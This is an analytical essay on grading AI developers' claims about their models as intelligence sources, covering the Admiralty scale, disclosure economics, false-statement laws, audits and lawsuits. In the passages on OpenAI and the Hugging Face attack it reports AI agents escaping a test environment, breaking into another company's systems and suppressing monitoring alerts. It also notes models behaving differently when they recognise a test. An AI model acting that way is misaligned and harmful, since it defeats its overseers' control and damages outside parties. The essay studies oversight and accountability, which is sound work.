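# Grading AI developers' claims about their own models as intelligence sources

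## How intelligence analysts grade a source, and what AI developers publish

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A small number of companies train them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These developers also supply most of what the public knows about the models, such as how well a model writes software, whether it could help someone make a weapon, what went wrong during training, and what the company will do if the next model is more dangerous. Outsiders can try a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see unreleased versions or internal test logs. For those, they depend on the developer's word, and the developer has a large stake in the answer.

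Intelligence services have long worked with sources of this sort. An agent inside a foreign ministry may know things that nobody else will disclose, but may also have debts, grudges or a second employer. An analyst who receives the agent's report usually cannot check it directly, yet it may be too useful to discard. Services therefore grade incoming reports, and the best-known grading system is the Admiralty scale.

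### The Admiralty scale

The scale comes from the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty and dates from around the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited it to the director, John Godfrey. NATO and the US Army took it over, with small changes of wording. Each report gets a letter for source reliability, meaning how far the source deserves trust in general, and a number for information credibility, meaning how likely this one statement is to be true. In the US Army's manual for collectors of human intelligence, *FM 2-22.3* (2006), the letters have these meanings:

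| Letter | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | No doubts about the source's authenticity, honesty or competence; past reports have all held up |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; most past reports have held up |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts, but the source has given valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Serious doubts, but the source has given valid information before |
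| E | Unreliable | The source lacks authenticity, honesty and competence, and has a history of bad information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No reporting history to go on |

The numbers apply to the statement:

| Number | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it; it makes sense and fits the other information |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation, but it makes sense and fits the other information |
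| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; it makes reasonable sense and fits some of the other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | No confirmation; possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | No confirmation; not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement, generally because the information is completely new |

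An F or a 6 means the analyst has too little evidence to judge, not that the analyst distrusts the source or the claim. A company that has just published its first model gets an F, however honest its staff may be, because it has no track record.

The two grades are separate because reliable sources are sometimes wrong and unreliable ones are sometimes right. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, links some well-known intelligence failures to neglect of one grade or the other. In 1973 Israeli intelligence set aside its human sources' warnings of the Egyptian attack in favour of what it already believed. Before the Iraq war of 2003, American and German services made the opposite mistake with a defector code-named Curveball. He described mobile weapons laboratories in fantastic detail, and the services believed him partly because of that detail, though no independent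 witness supported him. Tucker points out that detail from a single source should have lowered their confidence, since a very specific story is less probable than a vague one. Detail should raise confidence only when a second, independent source supplies the same detail. Readers could make the same mistake with a two-hundred-page technical report from one company.

Analysts have trouble assigning the two grades independently in practice. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, the psychologist Michael Samet (1975) describes a US Army field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports carried grades. Of the grades that officers did assign, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone made up 74%. Tucker cites an explanation from earlier research that B2 is an "accountability sweet spot" because it rates the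 report favorably without committing the officer to very much. In a follow-up, students on an intelligence course chose a different letter from the school's answer about 15% of the time and a different number 49% of the time, and a flow chart of simple questions did not help them.

In Samet's own experiment, 37 Army captains compared graded reports and assigned probabilities to them. About a quarter treated the letter and the number as independent. The rest assumed that a report with a good letter would also have a good number. Each captain was fairly consistent between sessions, but the captains differed widely in the probability they assigned to the same grade. A reader therefore learns rather little from a "B2" alone, and a grade is useful mainly when it comes with the reasons for it.

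### Four grounds for trusting or doubting a developer

Under *FM 2-22.3*, the letter grade depends entirely on the source's past reporting. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence issues to American intelligence agencies, uses broader criteria. Its factors include the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, as well as the information's accuracy, completeness and age, and whether anyone has validated it. For an AI developer, most of these reduce to four grounds: access, motive, track record and verifiability.

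A developer does best on access. Its staff have the model, the training data, the versions that never went on sale and the records of every internal test. They can also run the model with its safeguards switched off. British investigators use a scale, described in *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)* from the tax authority HMRC, that gives different numbers to information the source knows personally and information the source received second-hand. A developer's knowledge is nearly always first-hand. But its staff have to test the model to learn what it can do, and the results depend on elicitation, the effort they make to bring out the model's best performance. The results may also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently because of it.

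Motive is the developer's weak side. High scores attract customers and investors, while a finding of danger can delay a launch or bring in a regulator. The effect of this on belief is easiest to see with numbers. Tucker reads the Admiralty scale through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the source's report, P(H) is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand (roughly what the number rates), and P(E | H) is how probable the report would be if the hypothesis were true (roughly what the letter rates). P(E) is the probability that the source would make this report whether or not the hypothesis is true. Tucker objects that the scale lists its two values separately and never combines them using this formula.

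Take an invented case. An analyst thinks it an even bet whether a new model would give serious help to a poisoner. If it would not, the developer will announce as much 95% of the time. If it would, the developer will still announce that it would not 60% of the time, because the tests missed the ability or because the launch is near. The reassuring announcement then raises the probability that the model is harmless in this respect from 50% to 61%, which is not a lot. Now suppose the same developer, with the same habits, announces that the model would help a poisoner. It does this 40% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, so the probability of danger goes from 50% to 89%. The second announcement is a statement against interest, one that costs the speaker something if people believe it. The developer's general honesty is identical in both cases. (The sum changes if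 an alarming announcement also works as an advertisement for a powerful model, since the 5% would then be too low.)

A source's track record is easy to misjudge, although it looks like the simplest ground for a grade. Tucker cites a definition of reliability as the share of a source's claims on a topic that turned out to be true. Calculating that share requires counting all the checkable claims, not only the errors. A developer that publishes 400 checkable statements, 10 of them wrong, has an error rate of 2.5%, while one that publishes 20, with 2 wrong, has a rate of 10%. Yet critics will have found five times as many errors in the first developer's work. A developer that publishes nothing checkable has no recorded errors and belongs at F.

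The definition also has a weakness, which Tucker emphasizes. For the claims that matter most, there are often too few past cases to give a meaningful rate. An adversary can exploit this by feeding analysts many true but trivial reports before the one important lie. The difficulty remains even if a developer has no such plan, because a hundred accurate test scores are thin evidence about whether to trust a single statement that a model is safe to release.

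Verifiability varies more than the other three because it depends on the claim rather than the company. Anyone with an account can rerun a public test on a model that is on sale, but nobody outside the company can count how many employees have access to an unreleased one. Checking also requires independent sources. If a developer's score appears in its own report, then in a news story, then in an investor's slides, there is still only one source. In Tucker's example of independent agreement, two people who have never communicated each guess at a forgotten seven-digit code and come up with the same number. Neither is reliable, but the odds of a chance match are one in ten million, so once the analyst has ruled out some familiar number that both might have had in mind, the code is almost certainly right. An outside laboratory can add this kind of support by measuring a model itself, but not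 by copying the developer's figures into its own table.

### The documents

Developers publish several kinds of document, and much of the confusion over how far to trust them comes from reading one kind as if it were another.

The system card is the longest document that most readers will see. The developer publishes it with a model to report test results and safety judgements. The company's research and safety staff write it for outside researchers, journalists, regulators and the more careful business customers. A risk report is less tied to a launch. It is a periodic argument about how much risk the developer's models and practices pose, and its readers include the company's own leadership and any outside body that reviews the reasoning. The developer may remove passages from the public version, so an outsider may be grading an argument with some of its steps missing.

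A benchmark table is much shorter. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the table puts the new model's scores beside those of older and competing models. Researchers produce the numbers, but the table mostly serves people deciding what to buy. A score depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and a table seldom has room to describe the harness. Communications staff heavily shape the launch blog post, which often highlights the best rows of the table and adds customers' praise and remarks about the future.

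Security and safety staff, often advised by lawyers, write incident reports after something has gone wrong, for example when a model has broken out of a test environment. The reports are written for the people affected, officials and the press. They tend to contain statements against interest, though the company still chooses how far back the account starts. The last type of source is the closed briefing, in which executives or policy staff speak to officials in private. Outsiders learn of it, if at all, through someone's account, so Tucker's rule for hearsay applies, and the reliabilities along the chain are multiplied. If an official passes on a briefing with 0.9 fidelity and the briefing itself preserved only half of the truth, the account that reaches outsiders has a reliability of 0.45.

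The legal exposure for a false statement differs between these documents as well, and so does the care that goes into them.

### Five types of claim

One page of a system card can contain a test score, a description of the company's internal procedures and a prediction, and these deserve different treatment. Nearly all the claims a developer publishes about its models fall into five types. The examples are invented.

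| Claim type | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | "The model solves 81% of the tasks in this coding benchmark." | Someone else runs the same test with the same harness |
| Fact about internal practice | "No employee can copy the model without a second person's approval." | An inspection, a leak or a court case |
| Judgement that a danger is absent | "The model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon." | Nothing settles it fully; a stronger test can refute it |
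| Forecast | "Within two years our models will do a month of research unaided." | Time, if the wording is precise enough |
| Promise | "We will not release a model above this capability threshold without added protections." | The company's conduct when keeping the promise becomes expensive |

(A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections.)

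Giving a whole company one letter grade hides these differences. A developer might deserve a B for test scores, because outsiders keep rerunning them and getting similar numbers, and a D for forecasts, because it has predicted too much too soon several years in a row. An average grade of C would understate the reliability of its scores and overstate that of its forecasts. According to earlier research that Tucker quotes, a source's reliability can vary dramatically with the kind of information it gives. Similarly, British police guidance, the College of Policing's *Intelligence report*, calls for separate reports when items from one source concern totally different matters.

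A developer's judgement that a danger is absent needs the most care, because readers can easily mistake it for a test result. Testers' failure to get a working recipe from a model is a test result, but concluding that the model cannot produce one also requires assuming that the testers were skilled and tried hard enough. ODNI requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements, and to state any assumption their argument depends on. It also defines probability terms, so "very unlikely" in an American intelligence assessment means 5 to 20%. AI developers have no shared definitions, so when a risk report describes a catastrophe as "very unlikely", a reader cannot tell whether the company means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

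Promises don't fit the numerical grades well, because a promise is neither true nor false when a company makes it. An analyst can grade only the chance that the company will keep it. A broken promise may have been sincere, so it is more direct evidence against the company's future promises than against its honesty about test scores.

### Correct, complete and competent

An accurate statement can still leave the reader with a false belief. Suppose a developer runs a coding benchmark under five different harnesses, gets scores between 62% and 81%, and publishes only the 81%. An outside laboratory that copies the winning set-up will confirm the figure, and the claim will be graded 1, but a customer who expects 81% from an ordinary set-up will be disappointed. The number on the Admiralty scale measures correctness, so completeness needs a separate note on how many runs there were, which tests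 are missing, and which results from the last report have no counterpart in this one. Omission does the most harm in safety judgements, where one unpublished test that the model "failed" by showing a dangerous skill could outweigh twenty published ones that it passed.

The letter grade also combines honesty and competence, although a source can have one without the other. *FM 2-22.3* puts authenticity, trustworthiness and competency into the same grade, and the College of Policing likewise reserves its label "reliable" for sources that officers believe to be competent. A combined grade suits an officer who only needs to know whether to act on a tip. It is less useful to someone who wants to correct an error, because a D could describe a developer that slants its results or one that reports weak experiments in good faith. If the developer slants its results, the analyst should look for what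 it left out and who gained by the omission. If the experiments are weak, the analyst should examine the method, including how long the testers spent, what tools they gave the model, and whether anyone on the team knew enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer.

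## Why a developer might misstate, and what a false statement costs

An analyst who suspects a source slants its reports needs to know in which direction. For an AI developer, the direction depends on the kind of claim, and sometimes the developer has opposing motives within the same document.

### What a developer gains by misstating

The most familiar motive is to make a model seem more capable than it is, especially to investors, who pay for what they expect later models to achieve. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each (Anthropic 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News, in *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to the company's filing, as reported by Hindustan Times in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The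 valuation was about 46 times annual revenue at that rate, and most of it rested on beliefs about models that did not exist yet. Anthropic's costs add to the pressure, because its customers mostly pay by use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its finances, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. This motive mainly affects claims about test scores and forecasts.

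A developer can also gain by understating danger. If its staff conclude that a model could help someone build a weapon, the company may have to restrict who can use the model or add filters that irritate paying customers, and plaintiffs' lawyers could use the finding against it. This motive is most likely to distort judgements that a danger is absent and statements about internal practice, such as how closely staff watch a model during a test.

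Some critics suspect developers of the opposite, exaggerating the danger. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to bring on rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same accusation that month against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning control by a company over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. There is also a purely commercial version of the charge. The State of AI, a small news outlet, argues that talk of existential risk cost Anthropic little for years and set it apart from competitors as the careful company. (The critics have interests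 of their own. Meta was giving its models away at the time, and Ng and Sacks both invest in start-ups.)

Developers deny the charge. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told CNBC in 2023 that he disagreed with most of LeCun's remarks and that governments needed to start discussing the risks early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks in a public statement, saying that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, the California AI safety law his company had supported, spares firms with revenue below $500 million. The statute largely supports his description of the law. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the heavier duties apply only above that revenue. Smaller companies that train very large models still have to publish a short report and may not make false statements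 about catastrophic risk. Amodei's reply doesn't address the commercial version of the charge, since a warning could help sell a product even if it never led to a law.

A developer's conduct rarely reveals its motive. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The month before, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI might have asked for stricter rules as part of an attempt at regulatory capture, or because its models' actions had alarmed it.

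A developer's dated admission that its models broke into a named firm deserves more belief than a general remark that AI could be catastrophic. The admission exposes the company to lawsuits and cancelled contracts. The general remark does the speaker very little harm and may attract attention, so it hardly counts as a statement against interest.

### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when it is free to make, impossible to verify and binding on nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a reader can learn something from such statements, but only in coarse terms, which get coarser as the two sides' interests diverge.

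In a version of their standard example, a developer knows its model's true safety, s, and the reader does not. Every value of s between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The reader wants to trust the model exactly as much as it deserves, so the reader's loss is (a − s)², where a is the trust the reader places in it. The developer wants slightly more trust than that, so its loss is (a − s − b)², where b is the size of its bias, here 0.1.

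Suppose first that the developer reports an exact number and the reader believes it. A developer whose model is at 0.5 would then report 0.6. A reader who understands this subtracts 0.1, so the developer reports 0.7, the reader subtracts 0.2, and so on. The reader therefore can't rely on any exact number the developer reports.

Two vague labels can survive it. The developer calls the model "weak" if s is below some boundary and "strong" if it is above. At the boundary, which we can call t, the developer must be indifferent between the labels, because otherwise models just to one side of it would switch. A reader who hears "weak" places trust at the middle of the lower band, t/2. A reader who hears "strong" places it at the middle of the upper band, (1 + t)/2. The developer at the boundary wants t + b, which must lie halfway between these two values. Solving for t gives

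t = 1/2 − 2b

With b at 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the reader's trust is either 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.25 would like trust of 0.35. The honest label gets it 0.15, which is 0.20 too low, while the false label gets it 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. The developer tells the truth because the false label would miss its preferred level of trust by more.

With a smaller bias of 0.02, there can be up to five labels. Once b reaches 0.25, the lower band disappears and the developer's statements carry no information.

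The honesty in this example depends on the developer being worse off if readers trust its model too much. That is plausible if, say, a hospital that relies too heavily on the model would sue. A company that wants as much trust as possible, whatever the facts, will always choose the most reassuring label, so a sensible reader will ignore the label. The example also assumes that the reader knows the direction of the developer's bias, but people reading AI developers' statements about danger may not know whether to expect exaggeration or understatement.

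Crawford and Sobel show that a developer's bias hurts the developer as well as its readers. Readers correct for the bias on average, so the developer gains no extra trust overall, and it can no longer convey precise information when it wants to. An honest developer therefore has a selfish reason to accept outside tests and penalties for lying.

### Silence about facts that could be checked

Sometimes a developer can withhold a result but would be caught lying about it. Scores on public tests are roughly like this, because customers can rerun the tests. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why readers should then treat silence as bad news.

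Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and every developer knows its own score. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer with a score above 50 does better by publishing. The scores of those still silent now average 25, so readers lower their estimate to 25, and everyone above 25 publishes. The silent average falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

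The result holds only if publishing has no downside for the developer, readers notice that a score is missing, and they know that the developer has it. For tests of dangerous abilities, the first condition often isn't met, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help an attacker. California's SB 53 allows for this by letting a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full version for five years. If a redaction is marked, readers at least know that the developer withheld something.

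Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines what happens when readers don't know whether the speaker has the information. If the scores are the same as before but readers believe that only three in four developers ran the test, a silent developer may be hiding a bad score or may have nothing to report. Readers will then estimate a silent developer's score at 33. Out of 100 developers, the 25 that ran no test would average 50. Of the 75 that ran it, a third score below 33 and stay silent, which adds another 25 with an average of about 17. The 50 silent developers together average 33, so a developer gains by publishing only if it scored above 33. A developer that scored 20 can therefore hide among those that never ran the test, and readers will credit it with 33. If readers are 99% sure that developers run the test, the score below which developers stay silent falls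 to 9.

So a missing result means more when there is other evidence that the developer measured it, such as a published result on the same test for its previous model, or when the developer had publicly committed to reporting it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, but did not do so for its new releases. If the group is right, OpenAI may have published nothing because it did no assessment, which would not be very reassuring either.

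SB 53 makes it easier, in some cases, to interpret a developer's silence about a test result. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its own safety framework, along with their results. But the developer writes the framework. If it names particular tests, outsiders know which results to look for. If it is vague, they are like the investors in Dye's model, unable to tell whether the developer is withholding a result or has none.

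### How far an assurance should change a reader's mind

In the invented case of the poisoner, an admission of danger moved belief much further than a reassurance did. The same sum with new numbers shows how much a law against lying could help. Take a safeguard that is supposed to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, and suppose a reader thinks it equally likely to work or to fail. If it works, the developer says so 95% of the time. If it fails, the developer still says that it works 70% of the time. Then:

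P(works | "it works") = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 58%

In a hypothetical set of 200 safeguards, 100 work and 100 fail. Developers announce success for 95 of the working safeguards and 70 of the failed ones, so 95 of the 165 announcements are true.

Developers admit failure in the other 35 cases. Thirty of these safeguards fail and five work, so an admission raises the probability of failure from 50% to 86%.

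Some of the 70 false assurances may be lies, made by developers who know the safeguard fails, and others may be honest mistakes, made because the tests were too weak to find the fault. A law against lying would prevent only the lies. If 50 of the 70 are lies and the law prevents them all, the share of assurances that are true rises from 58% to 83% (95 of 115). If only 10 are lies, preventing them all raises it to just 61%. If developers are mostly honest but test badly, penalties should help little, and less than better tests would.

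The law may also lead developers who would have lied to stay silent instead of admitting the truth. Their silence would then be strong evidence that a safeguard had failed, as long as readers knew the developer had tested it.

### What the law charges for a false statement

A fine deters a lie when its amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the lie would earn. A $1 million fine that a developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying deters only lies worth less than $100,000. Fines vary greatly between developers' documents, and the table ranks the documents by the largest sum that a false statement in each could cost the company.

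| Document | Law | Largest stated penalty | Is intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus for a share sale | US Securities Act, section 11 | Investors' losses, up to the price they paid in the offering | No |
| Answer to a request from the European Commission | EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, negligence is enough |
| System card, risk report or published safety framework | California's SB 53; New York and Illinois laws from January 2027 | $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | No, but reasonable good faith is a defence |
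| Statement to US federal officials, including a closed briefing | 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | $500,000 for a company; five years in prison for a person | Yes |
| Launch blog post or benchmark table | FTC Act, section 5; state consumer law | Usually an order to stop for a first offence; state fines per violation | No |

Ranking by what individuals stand to lose would change the order, because only the statute on false statements to federal officials exposes an executive to prison for a single sentence in a meeting.

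A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which contains the prospectus. Anthropic's has been public since October 2026, and the Securities and Exchange Commission declared it effective on 18 November. Buyers can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the statement contains an untrue statement of material fact or a misleading omission, and they don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. They cannot recover more than the offering price. For Anthropic's 980 million shares, that theoretical maximum is about $81 billion, though a real case would be unlikely to approach it.

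The law gives opinions some protection, which matters when a developer judges that a danger is absent. In *Omnicare* (2015) the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it left out facts about how it reached the opinion and the omission misled investors. This could apply to a developer that said its model was safe without disclosing that it knew the supporting tests were poor.

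The warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence, because omitting a risk can bring a lawsuit and including one rarely does. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter notes that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic told investors that it could not guarantee the adequacy of its safeguards, but it would have said so whether or not they worked, so the statement is not evidence about them. The filing's factual statements deserve more attention. NDTV Profit reports that the filing repeats Anthropic's claim to have detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets in September 2025. LeCun had dismissed the original announcement as an attempt to scare people into regulation. Repeating the claim to investors does not prove it, but doing so exposed the company to a legal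 risk that it had not taken in a blog post.

Commentators disagree about how candid the filing is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, treated it as news that a company would tell investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company downplayed the danger to sound like a normal business. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the filing includes the warning but keeps it brief. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Securities law requires a company to disclose a danger only if it matters to the value of the shares.

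Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, its other publications carry more legal risk. Rule 10b-5, the general US ban on securities fraud, covers misleading statements in any medium, including a system card or an interview. Under this rule, investors must show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly. OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The rule also covers shares in private companies, but investors can more easily sue as a group when the statement has moved a market price.

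**System cards and risk reports.** SB 53 is the law that most directly covers the safety sections of a system card. It prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their own frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types, such as help with a biological weapon. The law does not cover inflated coding scores, but it seems to cover exaggerated claims of danger, because its wording does not distinguish between overstating and understating risk.

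The exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith protects a developer that was honestly wrong. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes during the first half of 2026. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the section on penalties mentions only large ones.

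New York similarly reduced the penalties in its RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the limit for a first violation is now $1 million, a tenth of the original figure, and that the limit for later violations dropped by the same proportion, to $3 million. Illinois adopted the same $1 million and $3 million limits in SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the three states' bans on false statements as similar.

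A developer can also choose which of its documents is subject to the law. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the company's Frontier Compliance Framework as its compliance document for SB 53 and its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic can be fined under SB 53 for failing to follow the framework but not for failing to follow the policy, though a false statement about either might still count as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk.

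These laws may discourage developers from talking about risk as well as from lying about it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that companies now have a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk. This is a fair worry about interviews and essays, which are voluntary, but a weaker one about system cards, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish their assessments in some form. A $1 million fine is also a stronger deterrent to lying about internal practice because the law protects employees who report violations, provided that their jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents.

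**Statements to officials.** Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, even when the speaker is not under oath. This gives executives a reason to be careful in closed briefings. The public benefits only indirectly, because it cannot compare a second-hand account of a briefing with what the executive said.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with turnover of $30 billion, the limit would be $900 million. It is unusual for such a rule to cover incomplete answers, and useful given how much a developer can mislead by omission. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. They apply to what the company tells the Commission, so they don't directly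 cover a system card written for the public.

**Launch posts and benchmark tables.** The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In its closest precedent, in 2025, it took action against Workado, a small firm that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had put it at 53% on general text. Workado had to stop making claims it could not support. A company usually pays a civil penalty only if it later breaches such an order, so it is unlikely to pay one for its first exaggerated benchmark table. State consumer laws can cost a company more because they allow a fine for each violation, up to $2,500 under California's Unfair Competition Law, and a popular product may produce many violations.

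### Required audits and the White House accord

Fines for false statements work only if someone finds the falsehood. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois has tried to supply one with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

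McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written shortly before the Illinois bill became law, describes its audit rules. Each year an outside auditor must determine whether a large developer has followed its published safety procedures. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must post a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, redacted where necessary. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Such an audit could raise confidence in facts about internal practice, which outsiders otherwise have almost no way to check. It will not show that a model is safe, since a developer can comply fully with weak procedures.

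At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that provides for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press reported the terms in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. But a company that falsely claimed to have appointed an auditor might still be liable for deceiving customers or investors. The signature is a promise, and readers should give it less weight than an auditor's published report.

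### Enforcement so far

State attorneys general have brought the main cases, relying on older laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a state law on deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. By November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

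California's case, filed on 16 November 2026, is the closest to the subject of system cards and risk reports. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had already escaped. The assurance concerned internal practice, which outsiders could hardly have checked before the attack. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked extensively and transparently to address it. No court has tested the allegations yet.

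The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance but does not mention SB 53. The state has not explained the choice there, but the older laws have advantages. They allow a judge to order changes in how the company works, and the Attorney General also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Under SB 53, the fine would have been at most $1 million per violation, and OpenAI could have argued that it acted in good faith.

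Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The complaint cites the company's own account that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, as proof of poor monitoring. According to the Associated Press, the state also relies on OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. These are statements against interest in the full sense, and the lawsuit shows how they can hurt the developer that makes them. But the state also accuses OpenAI of holding back. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state says that the company answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages, and that it admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times in testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. An analyst should not conclude from this figure that OpenAI loses control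 of its models more often than its competitors do, because a developer that had published no such count would have given the state no number to cite.

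## Evidence from medicine and pollution control on paid research and paid auditors

Crawford and Sobel's model gives a reason to expect a company with a stake in the answer to slant its statements, but it doesn't estimate how large the slant is in practice. Researchers have measured it in other industries. Drug companies pay for studies of their own products, much as AI developers test their own models. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid the auditors who measured their pollution, which is closer to a developer commissioning an outside test.

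### Who pays for drug research

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It examines whether studies of drugs and medical devices come out differently when the manufacturer pays. The reviewers collected 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding, and where they could, they pooled these comparisons rather than the trials themselves. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

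| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

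A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature, divided by the share of other studies with it. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favour the drug (a made-up number), a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies do. The reviewers rated the evidence for the 1.27 ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms is close to useless because its interval is so wide that sponsored studies could be either much more or much less favourable than others.

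The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often. A doctor who reads only the conclusions of a sponsored paper is therefore more likely to be misled than one who reads the data.

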